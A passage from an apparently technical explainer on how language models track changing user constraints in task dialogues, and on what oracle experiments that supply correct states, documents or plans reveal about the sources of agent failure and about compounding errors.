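| The pill is in two boxes, and the text removes it from one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The second situation is like one in which a user drops Friday for the restaurant but keeps it for the hotel. The larger model does better in all three situations, so the shortcut may matter less in the best models of late 2026.

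Scores on the box task also depend on how unnatural the task is. Evaluations such as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) had suggested that tracking requires billions of parameters and a lot of training on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) found tracking in much smaller models when the changes occurred in ordinary stories.

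### What an update leaves behind

In a causal transformer, the hidden states at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The model computes the hidden states at "north" before the user mentions the south, and later messages cannot change them. An update therefore adds a new value without erasing the old one. Dokme and Heck used probes to choose between the old and new values across 304 updates in SGD. The probes identified the old value at its own mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new value at its mention 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

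Probes trained to identify the current value at the decision site were right only 48% to 58% of the time on SGD and 51% to 59% on constructed dialogues. More flexible probes did no better on the four models tested. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from working out the current value at that site.

The models themselves sometimes did much better than the probes. The constructed dialogues came in pairs with the same two values but different final instructions, so that each value was correct once. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in both dialogues for 72.1% of pairs, and Qwen2.5 7B for 2.7%. Independent guessing would give 25%. Qwen got 43.4% of single dialogues right, so it must usually have given the same answer to both dialogues in a pair. When the probe was wrong, Llama 70B was still right 82% of the time. The larger models can evidently work out which value is current, but they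 do so in a place or form that these probes don't reach.

### Hiding the old and new mentions

To find out which mentions affect the query, Dokme and Heck masked the user's statement of a value from at least three turns earlier. Accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while masking other text of the same length changed it by less than one point. The slot probe results hardly changed, so the mask removed the value but not the model's representation of the slot as active. Patching in the hidden states of a different value made the models write that value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%.

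They then compared a mention that was still current with one that the user had replaced. In 214 pairs of dialogues, the user asks for one value, such as a cheap hotel, and later changes it to another. The last message either confirms the change or tells the system to ignore it. The first mention has the same words in the same place in both versions, but is outdated in only one. The measure is the model's relative support for the first value $v_1$ over the second value $v_2$, given the history $H$:

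$$z(H) = \log P(v_1 \mid H) - \log P(v_2 \mid H)$$

Masking the first mention lowered $z$ by 14.66 on average when it was current and by 6.31 when it was outdated. If the logarithms are natural, even the smaller drop cuts the odds of the outdated value by a factor of about 550. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because masking the only mention of any word makes a model less likely to write it. The difference between the two drops is better evidence of how the models treat outdated values. All eight gave the mention less weight once the user had replaced the value, but it still affected the outcome.

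The balance between old and new mentions also shifted as real SGD conversations continued. For each update, the experimenters masked the old and new mentions separately and subtracted the old mention's effect from the new one's. A positive number in the table means the model relied more on the new mention.

| Model | At the update | One turn later | Four turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +16.62 | +1.50 | −0.32 |
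| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.58 | −0.23 | −1.72 |
| Mistral 7B | +14.33 | +0.60 | −1.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +8.42 | −1.68 | −2.99 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +9.07 | +1.07 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +8.72 | −0.14 | −1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +19.21 | +3.14 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +9.28 | +1.41 | −0.55 |

After four turns, Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and the two OLMo models relied significantly more on the old mention. For the other four models, the difference was indistinguishable from noise.

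This doesn't mean the models went back to the old value. The masks covered only the original mentions, so if the assistant had since replied "here are some hotels in the south", the model could take the new value from there. The number of usable updates also fell from 727 to 334 over the four turns, so the columns cover different sets of conversations.

Outdated values caused few errors. In simulated conversations where the user had changed a value, Qwen2.5 7B put only the old value in its query in 29 of 753 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 121 of 884. Masking the old mention fixed 17 of 28 such errors for Qwen and 47 of 121 for Llama, and it almost never made a correct query wrong. Control masks fixed only 7% to 11%, so old mentions do cause some of these errors. Four other models made between five and nine such errors each in 3,000 conversations.

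### When old values pile up

A booking usually has one or two changes, but Wang and Sun (2025) tested far more in *Unable to Forget*. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 items, with 3 to 400 updates per item, and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 8 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. In most errors, the models gave a value that had been overwritten. Accuracy still fell with more updates when input length was held constant, and telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped.

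Larger models declined more slowly and had perfect accuracy when there were few outdated values, as in the simulated bookings. The risk is greater for an agent that reads hundreds of sensor readings or status changes. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), early values disrupted the recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models. Such errors are also hard to notice, since over 97% of the wrong answers in that study carried no sign of uncertainty.

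Newer models still have trouble with changing requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that the accuracy of GPT 5.5 and Kimi K2.6 on maths problems fell steadily as users revealed, revised and switched more of what they wanted.

### Whether the architecture sets a limit

Some theorists argue that transformers are badly suited to tracking any changing state. If each new state $s_t$ depends on the previous one and the new input $x_t$, then

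$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers. A model that updates its state step by step has to put each new state in a higher layer than the last, and eventually runs out of layers.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) builds on a proof that transformers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. It shows that the same limit applies to state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Following a ball under shuffled cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of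 layers can follow the cups through arbitrarily many moves. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates the result and distinguishes this kind of tracking from recall.

In practice, a model can track many steps before it reaches this limit. Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to track objects through a series of rearrangements. The models learned to merge neighbouring steps, computing $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$ instead of applying $a_0$ to $a_3$ one at a time, so eight steps take three rounds of merging. Some also used a shortcut based on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models didn't combine steps like this because the box task names every object explicitly, which makes each one easier to look up.

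Slot tracking is usually easier still. Mozer and colleagues note that for some update rules, a series of steps reduces to a single function of the inputs. The current area is normally the last one the user gave, so the model can look it up without calculating the earlier states. The theoretical limit therefore probably has little to do with why an agent searches in the wrong area. Requests such as "swap the two bookings" or "go back to the one before" are closer to the hard case.

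Writing out intermediate steps avoids the limit in theory, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) discusses, because each written step becomes a new input to the bottom layer. But this only works if the model uses what it wrote. When Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number for a guessing game, it chose 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

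### Three ways to leave out a constraint

Dokme and Heck combined two measurements to classify the constraints that models left out of their own queries. They applied the slot probe at the decision site, and they also gave the model the slot's name and compared the probability of the correct value with that of the most probable alternative.

- **Slot not represented ("structure").** The probe gives the slot a probability of 30% or less.
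- **Wrong value preferred ("binding").** The probe gives at least 70%, but the model finds another value more likely than the correct one.
- **Right value not used ("deployment").** The probe gives at least 70% and the model doesn't favour a wrong value, yet the constraint is missing from the query.

Everything else counts as ambiguous. The experimenters then added only the missing slot's name to the model's query and let it write the value.

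| Type of omission | Qwen2.5 7B: cases | Repaired | Llama 3.1 8B: cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot not represented | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Wrong value preferred | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Right value not used | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

In all six models that took this test, showing the model the slot's name repaired significantly more of the unused values than of the unrepresented slots. Part of this difference comes from the sorting itself, which already checks how the model behaves when it sees the name. The types are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Qwen filled in nearly half of the slots that it supposedly didn't represent, so either the probe missed a weak signal or the name was enough to make the model look back at the text.

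Small models seem to have more trouble remembering to include a constraint than choosing between its old and new values. Wrong-value cases made up only about 7% of the 2,876 omissions in seven models. This agrees with the tracking experiments, in which models recovered many more values once they had the slot names.

### A controller that edits the query

The State–Action Controller that Dokme and Heck built makes use of this pattern. It takes the list of active slots from the probe and the values from the user's messages. After the model drafts a query, the controller goes through four steps:

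1. It proposes adding any missing slot that the probe rates above 70%, and deleting any included slot rated below 50%. Between these thresholds, it leaves the model's choice alone.
2. It cancels a deletion if the user's latest statement about the slot supports a value.
3. It fills each added slot with the latest value the user gave. It replaces an existing value only if the user later gave a different one in a message containing a phrase that signals a change.
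4. It checks that the values are legal and that the query still parses. If the query fails, it runs the model's original draft.

Suppose that in the invented booking, a model drafts a hotel search with area=north and parking=yes after the user has switched to the south. The probe gives 97% for area, 86% for price range and 12% for parking. The controller adds pricerange=cheap from the user's second message and deletes parking, which the user never mentioned. It also changes north to south if "instead" is on its list of phrases.

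The experimenters compared this controller with two kinds of tracker that write out a full belief state before each search. One was the same language model, prompted with 0, 5 or 10 examples. The other was T5, a small model trained on the same 22,083 decision points as the probe. Five models each held 1,000 conversations with a simulated user under every method, and the table gives the averages. A query counts as exact if it matches the reference in every slot. The last two columns show what happened to the model's drafts.

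| Method | Task success | Exact queries | Same database results | Correct drafts kept | Wrong drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | 37.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompted tracker, no examples | 32.8% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Prompted tracker, 5 examples | 34.8% | 38.4% | 49.3% | 52.2% | 23.8% |
| Prompted tracker, 10 examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 50.4% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
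| Trained T5 tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 57.5% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller, cautious (90%/30%) | 34.9% | 53.4% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 26.8% |
| Controller, main setting (70%/50%) | 37.1% | 62.1% | 64.0% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Controller, no middle range (50%/50%) | 36.0% | 61.7% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 41.7% |
| Query built from the true state | 42.3% | 98.3% | 90.7% | – | – |

The controller's clearest advantage is that it rarely makes a correct query wrong, whereas the prompted trackers did this to about half of the correct queries. It also adds only 5 to 7 milliseconds per decision on the two models timed, while each tracker runs about five more times per conversation.

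Its effect on task success is less impressive. It ties with T5, and its 0.8-point lead over the prompted tracker with ten examples is within the noise. Task success rose for all five models, but OLMo 2 7B's 24.6-point improvement accounts for half of the average gain over the model alone.

Much of the improvement in the queries comes from simple cleaning, which a developer can do without a probe. Just deleting slots with illegal values from the logged drafts would have raised the share of exact queries from 31.8% to 44.5%, and the share of matching database results from 37.9% to 55.2%.

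The controller also does little about outdated values. Only 355 of its 21,591 edits replaced one value with another. In a separate replay of earlier omissions, it restored 83.3% of the unused values but only 13.1% of the constraints for which the model preferred a wrong value. Often the user's messages didn't contain the right value. On human-written MultiWOZ dialogues, the controller missed 1,576 names, 1,014 of which appeared only in the assistant's messages.

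On those human-written dialogues, the controller raised the share of exact queries from 16.8% to 32.6%, so its benefit isn't limited to simulated language. Task success was measured only with simulated users, but the controller's gain hardly changed when GPT-4o mini reworded their messages. Each simulated conversation concerned a single hotel, restaurant or attraction search, and the models in the full comparison had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models also had to write each query immediately, within 40 tokens. Current agents usually reason first, which gives them a chance to restate the current values, so the failure rates may not apply to them. Developers who use a closed model through an API can't build this controller because they can't read the model's hidden states.

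The last row of the table shows the results when the experimenters built queries from the true current state. Of these queries, 98.3% were exact, but only 42.3% of conversations succeeded. The controller had already gained 9.9 of the 15.1 points available from better queries. With the near-perfect queries, OLMo 2 32B succeeded in 69.0% of conversations and Llama 3.1 8B in 22.3%, so most of Llama's failures had causes other than inexact queries.

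## What happens when the correct values are supplied

Building queries from the true state raised success in Dokme and Heck's conversations from 27.2% to only 42.3%. This was an oracle experiment, in which the experimenter replaces one intermediate output of a system with the correct value, leaves everything else unchanged and reruns the task. The change in success shows how much the system's errors at that step had lowered it.

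Suppose that in the invented booking, a tracker misses the change of area at turn 4 and the system books Alder Lodge, in the north. The experimenter writes area=south into the belief state and reruns the dialogue. If the system now books Quayside Rooms, the tracking error caused the failure. If it now offers a hotel that isn't in the database, tracking wasn't the only problem.

It's easier to compare systems by the share of failures that the oracle removes. If a system succeeds at rate $S_{\text{own}}$ with its own output and $S_{\text{oracle}}$ with the correct one, that share is

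$$R = \frac{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{own}}}{1 - S_{\text{own}}}$$

The remaining failures come from other steps, or from the way the experimenter keeps score.

### Five models with the correct belief state

Hudeček and Dušek ran this experiment in 2023 with ChatGPT and four open models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. In the oracle runs of their three-call system, they replaced the model's own state with the dataset's reference state. On MultiWOZ the database search also depends on the state, so the call that writes the reply received both the correct state and the matches for it. In one sample prompt for that call, the state is a cheap price range and the database result is 23 hotels. The reply includes the number of hotels and a question about where the customer would like to stay. Replies contain placeholders for names and addresses, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

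Each model ran with and without examples in its prompt. For the runs with examples, a search program picked two similar conversation snippets from a store of ten per domain, about 0.6% of the MultiWOZ training data. The prompt also included a copy of each snippet with some values swapped, to show the model what a wrong answer looks like.

| Model | Examples | JGA | Success, own state | Success, correct state | Failures removed |
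|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | no | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 15% |
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | no | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4% |
| OPT-IML 30B | no | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 3% |
| GPT-NeoXT 20B | no | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2% |
| ChatGPT | yes | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 43% |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | yes | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 33% |
| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | yes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 37% |
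| OPT-IML 30B | yes | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 25% |
| GPT-NeoXT 20B | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 24% |

Supplying the correct states reduced ChatGPT's failure rate from 56% to 32% with examples, and from 69% to 53% without them. Tracking errors clearly caused many failures, but even with examples and a perfect tracker, ChatGPT would have failed about a third of these dialogues.

The weaker models' results show that the last column shouldn't be read too literally. Alpaca gained 4 points from correct states alone and 2 points from examples alone, but 37 points from both together. Without examples, it apparently couldn't write a useful reply even when given the correct state. The share of Alpaca's failures caused by tracking errors could therefore be 4% or 37%, depending on what else is in the prompt. ChatGPT shows a milder version of this pattern, gaining 16 points from correct states, 13 from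 examples, and 37 from both.

Trained systems did better than any of these models. The best published MultiWOZ results that Hudeček and Dušek list are a JGA of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.82, which come from separate papers. So a trained system that made some errors tracking the state itself still beat ChatGPT with the correct state. Many of ChatGPT's remaining failures must have been avoidable, although a trained system also learns the reply format that the scoring program requires.

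The "correct" states came from the noisy labels of MultiWOZ 2.2, so some were wrong. Tests that supply these states will tend to understate how much tracking errors hurt performance.

Hudeček and Dušek also supplied the correct domain when the system chose its examples. This didn't help, and it made some results worse. They suggest that some exchanges, such as giving an address or saying goodbye, look alike in every domain, so a search restricted to the correct domain can miss the most useful example.

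### The failures that correct states left

Some of the remaining failures may come from testing on recorded dialogues. Hudeček and Dušek had six annotators, all with a background in linguistics or language processing, talk to the two strongest models and judge the results.

| | ChatGPT | Tk-Instruct 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 25 | 25 |
| Successful dialogues | 76% | 64% |
| Successful parts of dialogues (one domain each) | 81% | 71% |
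| All information captured correctly | 88% | 66% |
| Clarifications or corrections per dialogue | 1.08 | 1.68 |

ChatGPT's 76% success rate with live users is higher than its 68% with correct states in the automatic test. Live users can correct the system, which repairs the state without an oracle. But the trial had only 25 dialogues. ChatGPT succeeded in 19, which is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 89%, and Tk-Instruct succeeded in only three fewer. The annotators may also have been more generous than the automatic scoring.

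Hudeček and Dušek then read about 20 failed dialogues per model and sorted the errors into two groups. They call an error prompt-recoverable if better instructions would probably fix it. Examples are a state in the wrong format, a value in the user's words instead of the database's, and a real hotel name where the reply should have a placeholder. Ordinary code can also repair most of these. Correct states can't prevent the placeholder error, so it could account for some of the failures that remain in the oracle result, even though a user would be happy with the real name.

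A better prompt probably wouldn't fix the other group, inherent errors. The most important was offering places that weren't in the database, which happened in about 10% to 20% of the dialogues examined. GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML wrote too much in more than half of their failed dialogues, sometimes inventing the user's next messages. Tk-Instruct copied the belief state from an example in about 10% of cases. Supplying the correct state prevents this copying, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing places.

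The labels describe the models of 2023. Models no longer typically run on past the end of a reply, but they still sometimes invent values when a tool fails.

### A score that rises by definition

On the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, the four open models succeeded in 8% to 17% of dialogues when they used their own states and 22% to 25% when they were given correct ones. Hudeček and Dušek left ChatGPT out of this test to save money. Much of the improvement is not further evidence that tracking errors lower success rates.

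Their definition of success on SGD requires the system to capture every slot correctly. An oracle state always meets that condition, so the score would rise even if the replies stayed the same.

The database results on SGD didn't depend on the state either. SGD comes without a real database, so the prompts contained the results recorded in the dataset, and these were right even when the model's state was wrong. This removes the main way a tracking error does harm, as when a wrong area on MultiWOZ leads to the wrong hotels.

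In the oracle setting, the slot condition was already met, but about three quarters of the dialogues still failed, presumably because the replies left out something the user had asked for. Providing examples hardly changed this.

### Handing over the right documents

Newer oracle experiments mostly supply something other than a belief state, because agents don't write one. Early text-to-SQL experiments supplied background knowledge, such as the definition of a term in the question. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), which introduced the BIRD benchmark, reports that this knowledge raised GPT-4's accuracy on the test set from 34.9% to 54.9%, eliminating 31% of the failures.

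*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) extends the τ-bench customer-service tests to a simulated bank with 698 documents on its products, policies and procedures. An agent has 14 tools from the start. Another 51 are described only in the documents, so the agent has to find each one's description before using it. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and graders check the final state of the bank's database.

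In the oracle runs, the agent received exactly the documents its task required. Two reviewers who hadn't written the task checked that this set was complete and contained no unnecessary documents, and worked through at least one solution by hand. The table compares these runs with runs in which the agent searched the documents using terminal commands, which performed best on average among the search methods tested.

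| Model | Agent searches | Documents supplied | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% | 5% |

Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a post by the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best model at launch scored 25.5% and that the highest score with the documents supplied was about 40%. The two scores come from different models. Supplying the documents raised GPT-5.2's score by only 7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 15.

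How much a model gains from receiving all the required documents depends on how well it can use them as well as on how many it had been missing. With one of the other search tools, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the required documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Given the full set, Claude improved by 21.4 points and GPT-5.2 by 7.5, even though GPT-5.2 had been missing more documents.

Part of the oracle's benefit also comes from someone having already picked out the 19 or so documents that matter. When Shi and colleagues instead put all 698 documents into the prompt, the best models solved about 12% of tasks. That was worse than when they had to search, even though the prompt contained every required document. Without any documents, the average was about 2%.

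Many tasks remain hard after that decision. In one, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a pending dispute, so an agent fails if it handles the dispute and the credit limit request in the wrong order. Many agents followed the order in which the user had asked. In another task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the user claims that the bank has approved it. Many agents credited the money without checking the claim, even though they already had the correct status.

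Scores have risen considerably since the launch. Sierra later measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which had a choice of search methods and made fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the bank tasks, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The newest models may be missing because, according to the newsletter The Code, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its main index in September 2026.

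These newer models score above the 39.7% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached when given the documents, even though they have to find the documents themselves. The set-ups differ somewhat, but the "ceiling" was evidently a limit of the models of early 2026, not of the tasks. It is not yet known how much the newer models would gain from being given the documents.

### Supplying a plan

Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) went further and gave the agent a plan to follow. Their benchmark, *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, has 1,150 office tasks across eight domains, with 512 tools, and uses hand-written database checks to determine whether a task succeeded. For each task, an expert wrote a step-by-step plan explaining which policies apply and why the order of the steps matters. The table gives success rates without a plan, with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with the expert's plan.

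| Model and domain | No plan | Claude's plan | Human plan | Failures removed by human plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, IT service | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B, customer service | 3.8% | 16.8% | 37.2% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B, IT service | 5.6% | 12.2% | 23.3% | 19% |
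| Qwen3 4B, human resources | 7.1% | 19.6% | 36.4% | 32% |

The middle column for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a useful control that most oracle experiments lack. In it, the model follows a plan it wrote itself, so it gets the benefit of planning first without any correct information from outside. Planning first accounts for 25% to 30% of the gain from the human plan, and the rest comes from the human plan being better than the model's own.

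A small model with a good plan can beat a much larger one without. Qwen3 4B did so against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all three domains. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck, and they have a second piece of evidence. All their runs already supplied the right tools, and adding up to 15 irrelevant ones made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Distractors did much more harm in FuncBenchGen, where functions have meaningless names.)

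However, the experiment can't separate planning from state tracking. A common failure was to create a record without first looking up the one it should belong to, such as a new topic in the human resources system with no valid category. An agent might do this because it planned badly, or because it lost track of which identifiers it had already obtained. A plan that lists the lookup prevents the error in both cases. Premature calls in FuncBenchGen presented the same difficulty.

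Even with the expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 44% of the customer-service tasks and two thirds of the IT tasks. Without a plan, later models do better than earlier ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of tasks in its own version of the benchmark, compared with 37.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the original study.

*τ²-bench* (2025) gave two models an oracle plan, the exact sequence of tool calls that solves a phone customer's problem. The user controls the phone and has to make some of the calls, so the agent still has to talk the user through them. The plan raised success for both models, and more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. In a separate run, there was no user and the agent operated everything itself. Compared with that run, having to work through a user lowered success by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, so a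 good part of the difficulty lay in the conversation.

### Showing the agent every change in the database

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the oracle closest to a belief state. The paper introduces an office system in which one action can set off others that the agent never sees. For example, assigning a laptop to an employee who already has several devices lowers that employee's security clearance, which makes the system take away another device. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded, so its information about who holds what is outdated.

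In the oracle runs, the agent also received a log of every change, listing the table, column, old value and new value. The results table below covers 50 tasks per model. Its last two columns count only tasks in which the agent met the goal without breaking a rule.

| Model | Goal met | Goal met, with log | No rule broken | No rule broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
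| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

With so few tasks, each one is worth two points. GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement in the last column is a rise from one task to seven, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from four to seven, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from two to fifteen is more convincing.

In Hudeček and Dušek's experiment, everything in a correct belief state is already in the conversation, so a better model could have written it. The log in this experiment contains values that the tools never returned, which the agent could have learned only by looking the records up again. The gain therefore measures missing information more than poor tracking.

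Agents still failed most tasks when given the log, and one reason may be its size. In a sample log, a single operation produced 88 entries in four tables. An agent has to notice that one of those entries records a lower clearance, remember it and change its next action. The log contains both the old and new values, and models had trouble telling current values from outdated ones when both were in the text.

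### When one correction changes the effect of another

Engineers used oracle experiments on other multi-step systems well before language models ran tools. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities it detects, a second turns these into possible captions, and a third picks the best one. Crowd workers corrected the output of each component for 1,000 images, and other workers judged the final captions.

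| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the final choice of caption helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had assumed mattered most. The earlier components also limited the results. For about a fifth of the images, none of the top ten captions was satisfactory, so even a perfect picker would have failed on them.

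Correct inputs sometimes made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. The caption writer had learned that teddy bears rarely wear glasses, so after workers corrected the list, it described a person instead. Across all the images, correcting only the activities left slightly fewer satisfactory captions than before (57.1%). Nushi and colleagues explain that a later component may have adapted to the mistakes of an earlier one, so removing those mistakes can expose new errors.

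The phone-support tests in *τ²-bench* show a similar effect. A more detailed policy document, with a workflow for each type of problem, slightly improved success in ordinary runs but lowered it for both models when the agent also had the oracle plan. *τ²-bench* suggests that the workflow confused an agent that already had the exact steps.

Because of these interactions, the shares of failures measured in separate oracle experiments may not add up to 100%. A dialogue that fails because of two errors will still fail if only one is fixed, so it appears in neither experiment's share. Testing the corrections together as well as separately, as Hudeček and Dušek did with states and examples, at least reveals the problem.

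### Unnatural inputs and unavailable help

A correct value can also contradict the rest of the model's input. Suppose an agent has just told the user about Alder Lodge in the north, and the experimenter then corrects the agent's record to the south. The record now contradicts the agent's last message, and the model has to use one or the other. In real use the two would usually agree, because the same model produced both. This might be why some models improve less than expected when given correct values. In ToolDial, GPT-4o mini tracked new requests less accurately when its prompt contained the correct earlier states.

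The opposite bias is also possible, because a clean, complete record shows the model what good output looks like and draws attention to the values that matter. In FuncBenchGen, restating values that GPT-5 had already found raised its success, even though this added no new information. Giving a model all of the user's information in one prompt also changes both the layout and the content of the task. Isolating the effect of correctness would require comparing a correct record with an equally tidy one that contains the model's own values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-written plans come close to that comparison, and Hudeček and Dušek's ordinary runs come closer. In those runs, the model's own state appears where the correct state would otherwise go in the prompt, so most of the difference should come from the values.

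Developers can't get most of these oracles in practice, because nobody can choose the 19 relevant documents or write an expert plan for a request that hasn't arrived yet. Gupta and colleagues note that even change logs, which real systems can produce, are often unavailable to an agent because of cost, delay or security restrictions. The logs also raised the cost of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.79 to $3.60.

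A more practical experiment replaces the model's output with that of a better component that already exists. Nushi and colleagues similarly suggest applying only some of the human corrections, to simulate an improved component instead of a perfect one. Huo and colleagues ran the practical version, improving GPT-5's SQL with other models' imperfect clarifying conversations. For dialogue, Hudeček and Dušek propose pairing a general model with a tracker trained for the domain. Based on their oracle runs, ChatGPT could have gained at most about 24 points from this with examples in the prompt, and a tracker with a JGA of 0.60 would presumably have delivered only part of that gain.

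## How errors build up within one interaction

An agent that gets most single steps right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step goes right with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and one mistake ruins the task. Two steps then both go right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 95% per step, an agent gets through ten steps about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets through a hundred steps about 37% of the time. (The formula resembles pass^k, but $n$ counts steps within one attempt, while $k$ counts whole attempts.)

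Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

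Real agents depart from this model because some steps are harder than others, agents and users correct some mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

### Accuracy per task and per session

Differences in accuracy between steps barely change the success rate if every conversation has the same mix of easy and hard steps. A ten-step conversation whose steps alternate between 99% and 91% accuracy succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 60% if every step is 95% accurate. The differences matter more when some conversations are harder than others. If steps never fail in half of all conversations and are 90% accurate in the other half, the average accuracy is still 95%, but 67% of ten-step conversations succeed because all the failures occur in the harder half.

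*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on WildToolBench, which has 256 conversations with four tasks each. A task may need one tool call, several calls, a question to the user or no tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model overall, solved 94.9% of the tasks that needed no tool and 40.2% of those that needed several calls. It solved 61.0% of all tasks but solved all four in only 14.5% of conversations.

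The table gives accuracy at each position for six models. The "Product" column multiplies the four figures, which is what independent errors would give.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Product | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1% | 63.7% | 52.0% | 50.4% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.6% | 53.5% | 44.5% | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1% | 57.8% | 52.7% | 44.5% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
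| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 45.7% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| xLAM-2 70B | 64.1% | 51.6% | 42.6% | 36.7% | 5.2% | 7.8% |

So most of the gap between the two kinds of score is plain multiplication. The observed share is a little higher than the product for all six models, as it should be if some conversations are easier than others. An exact formula has to use the accuracy of each step among the conversations that have gone right so far:

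$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

This formula does not depend on what happens after the first mistake. If one error causes five more, the average accuracy per task falls, but the share of perfect conversations stays the same.

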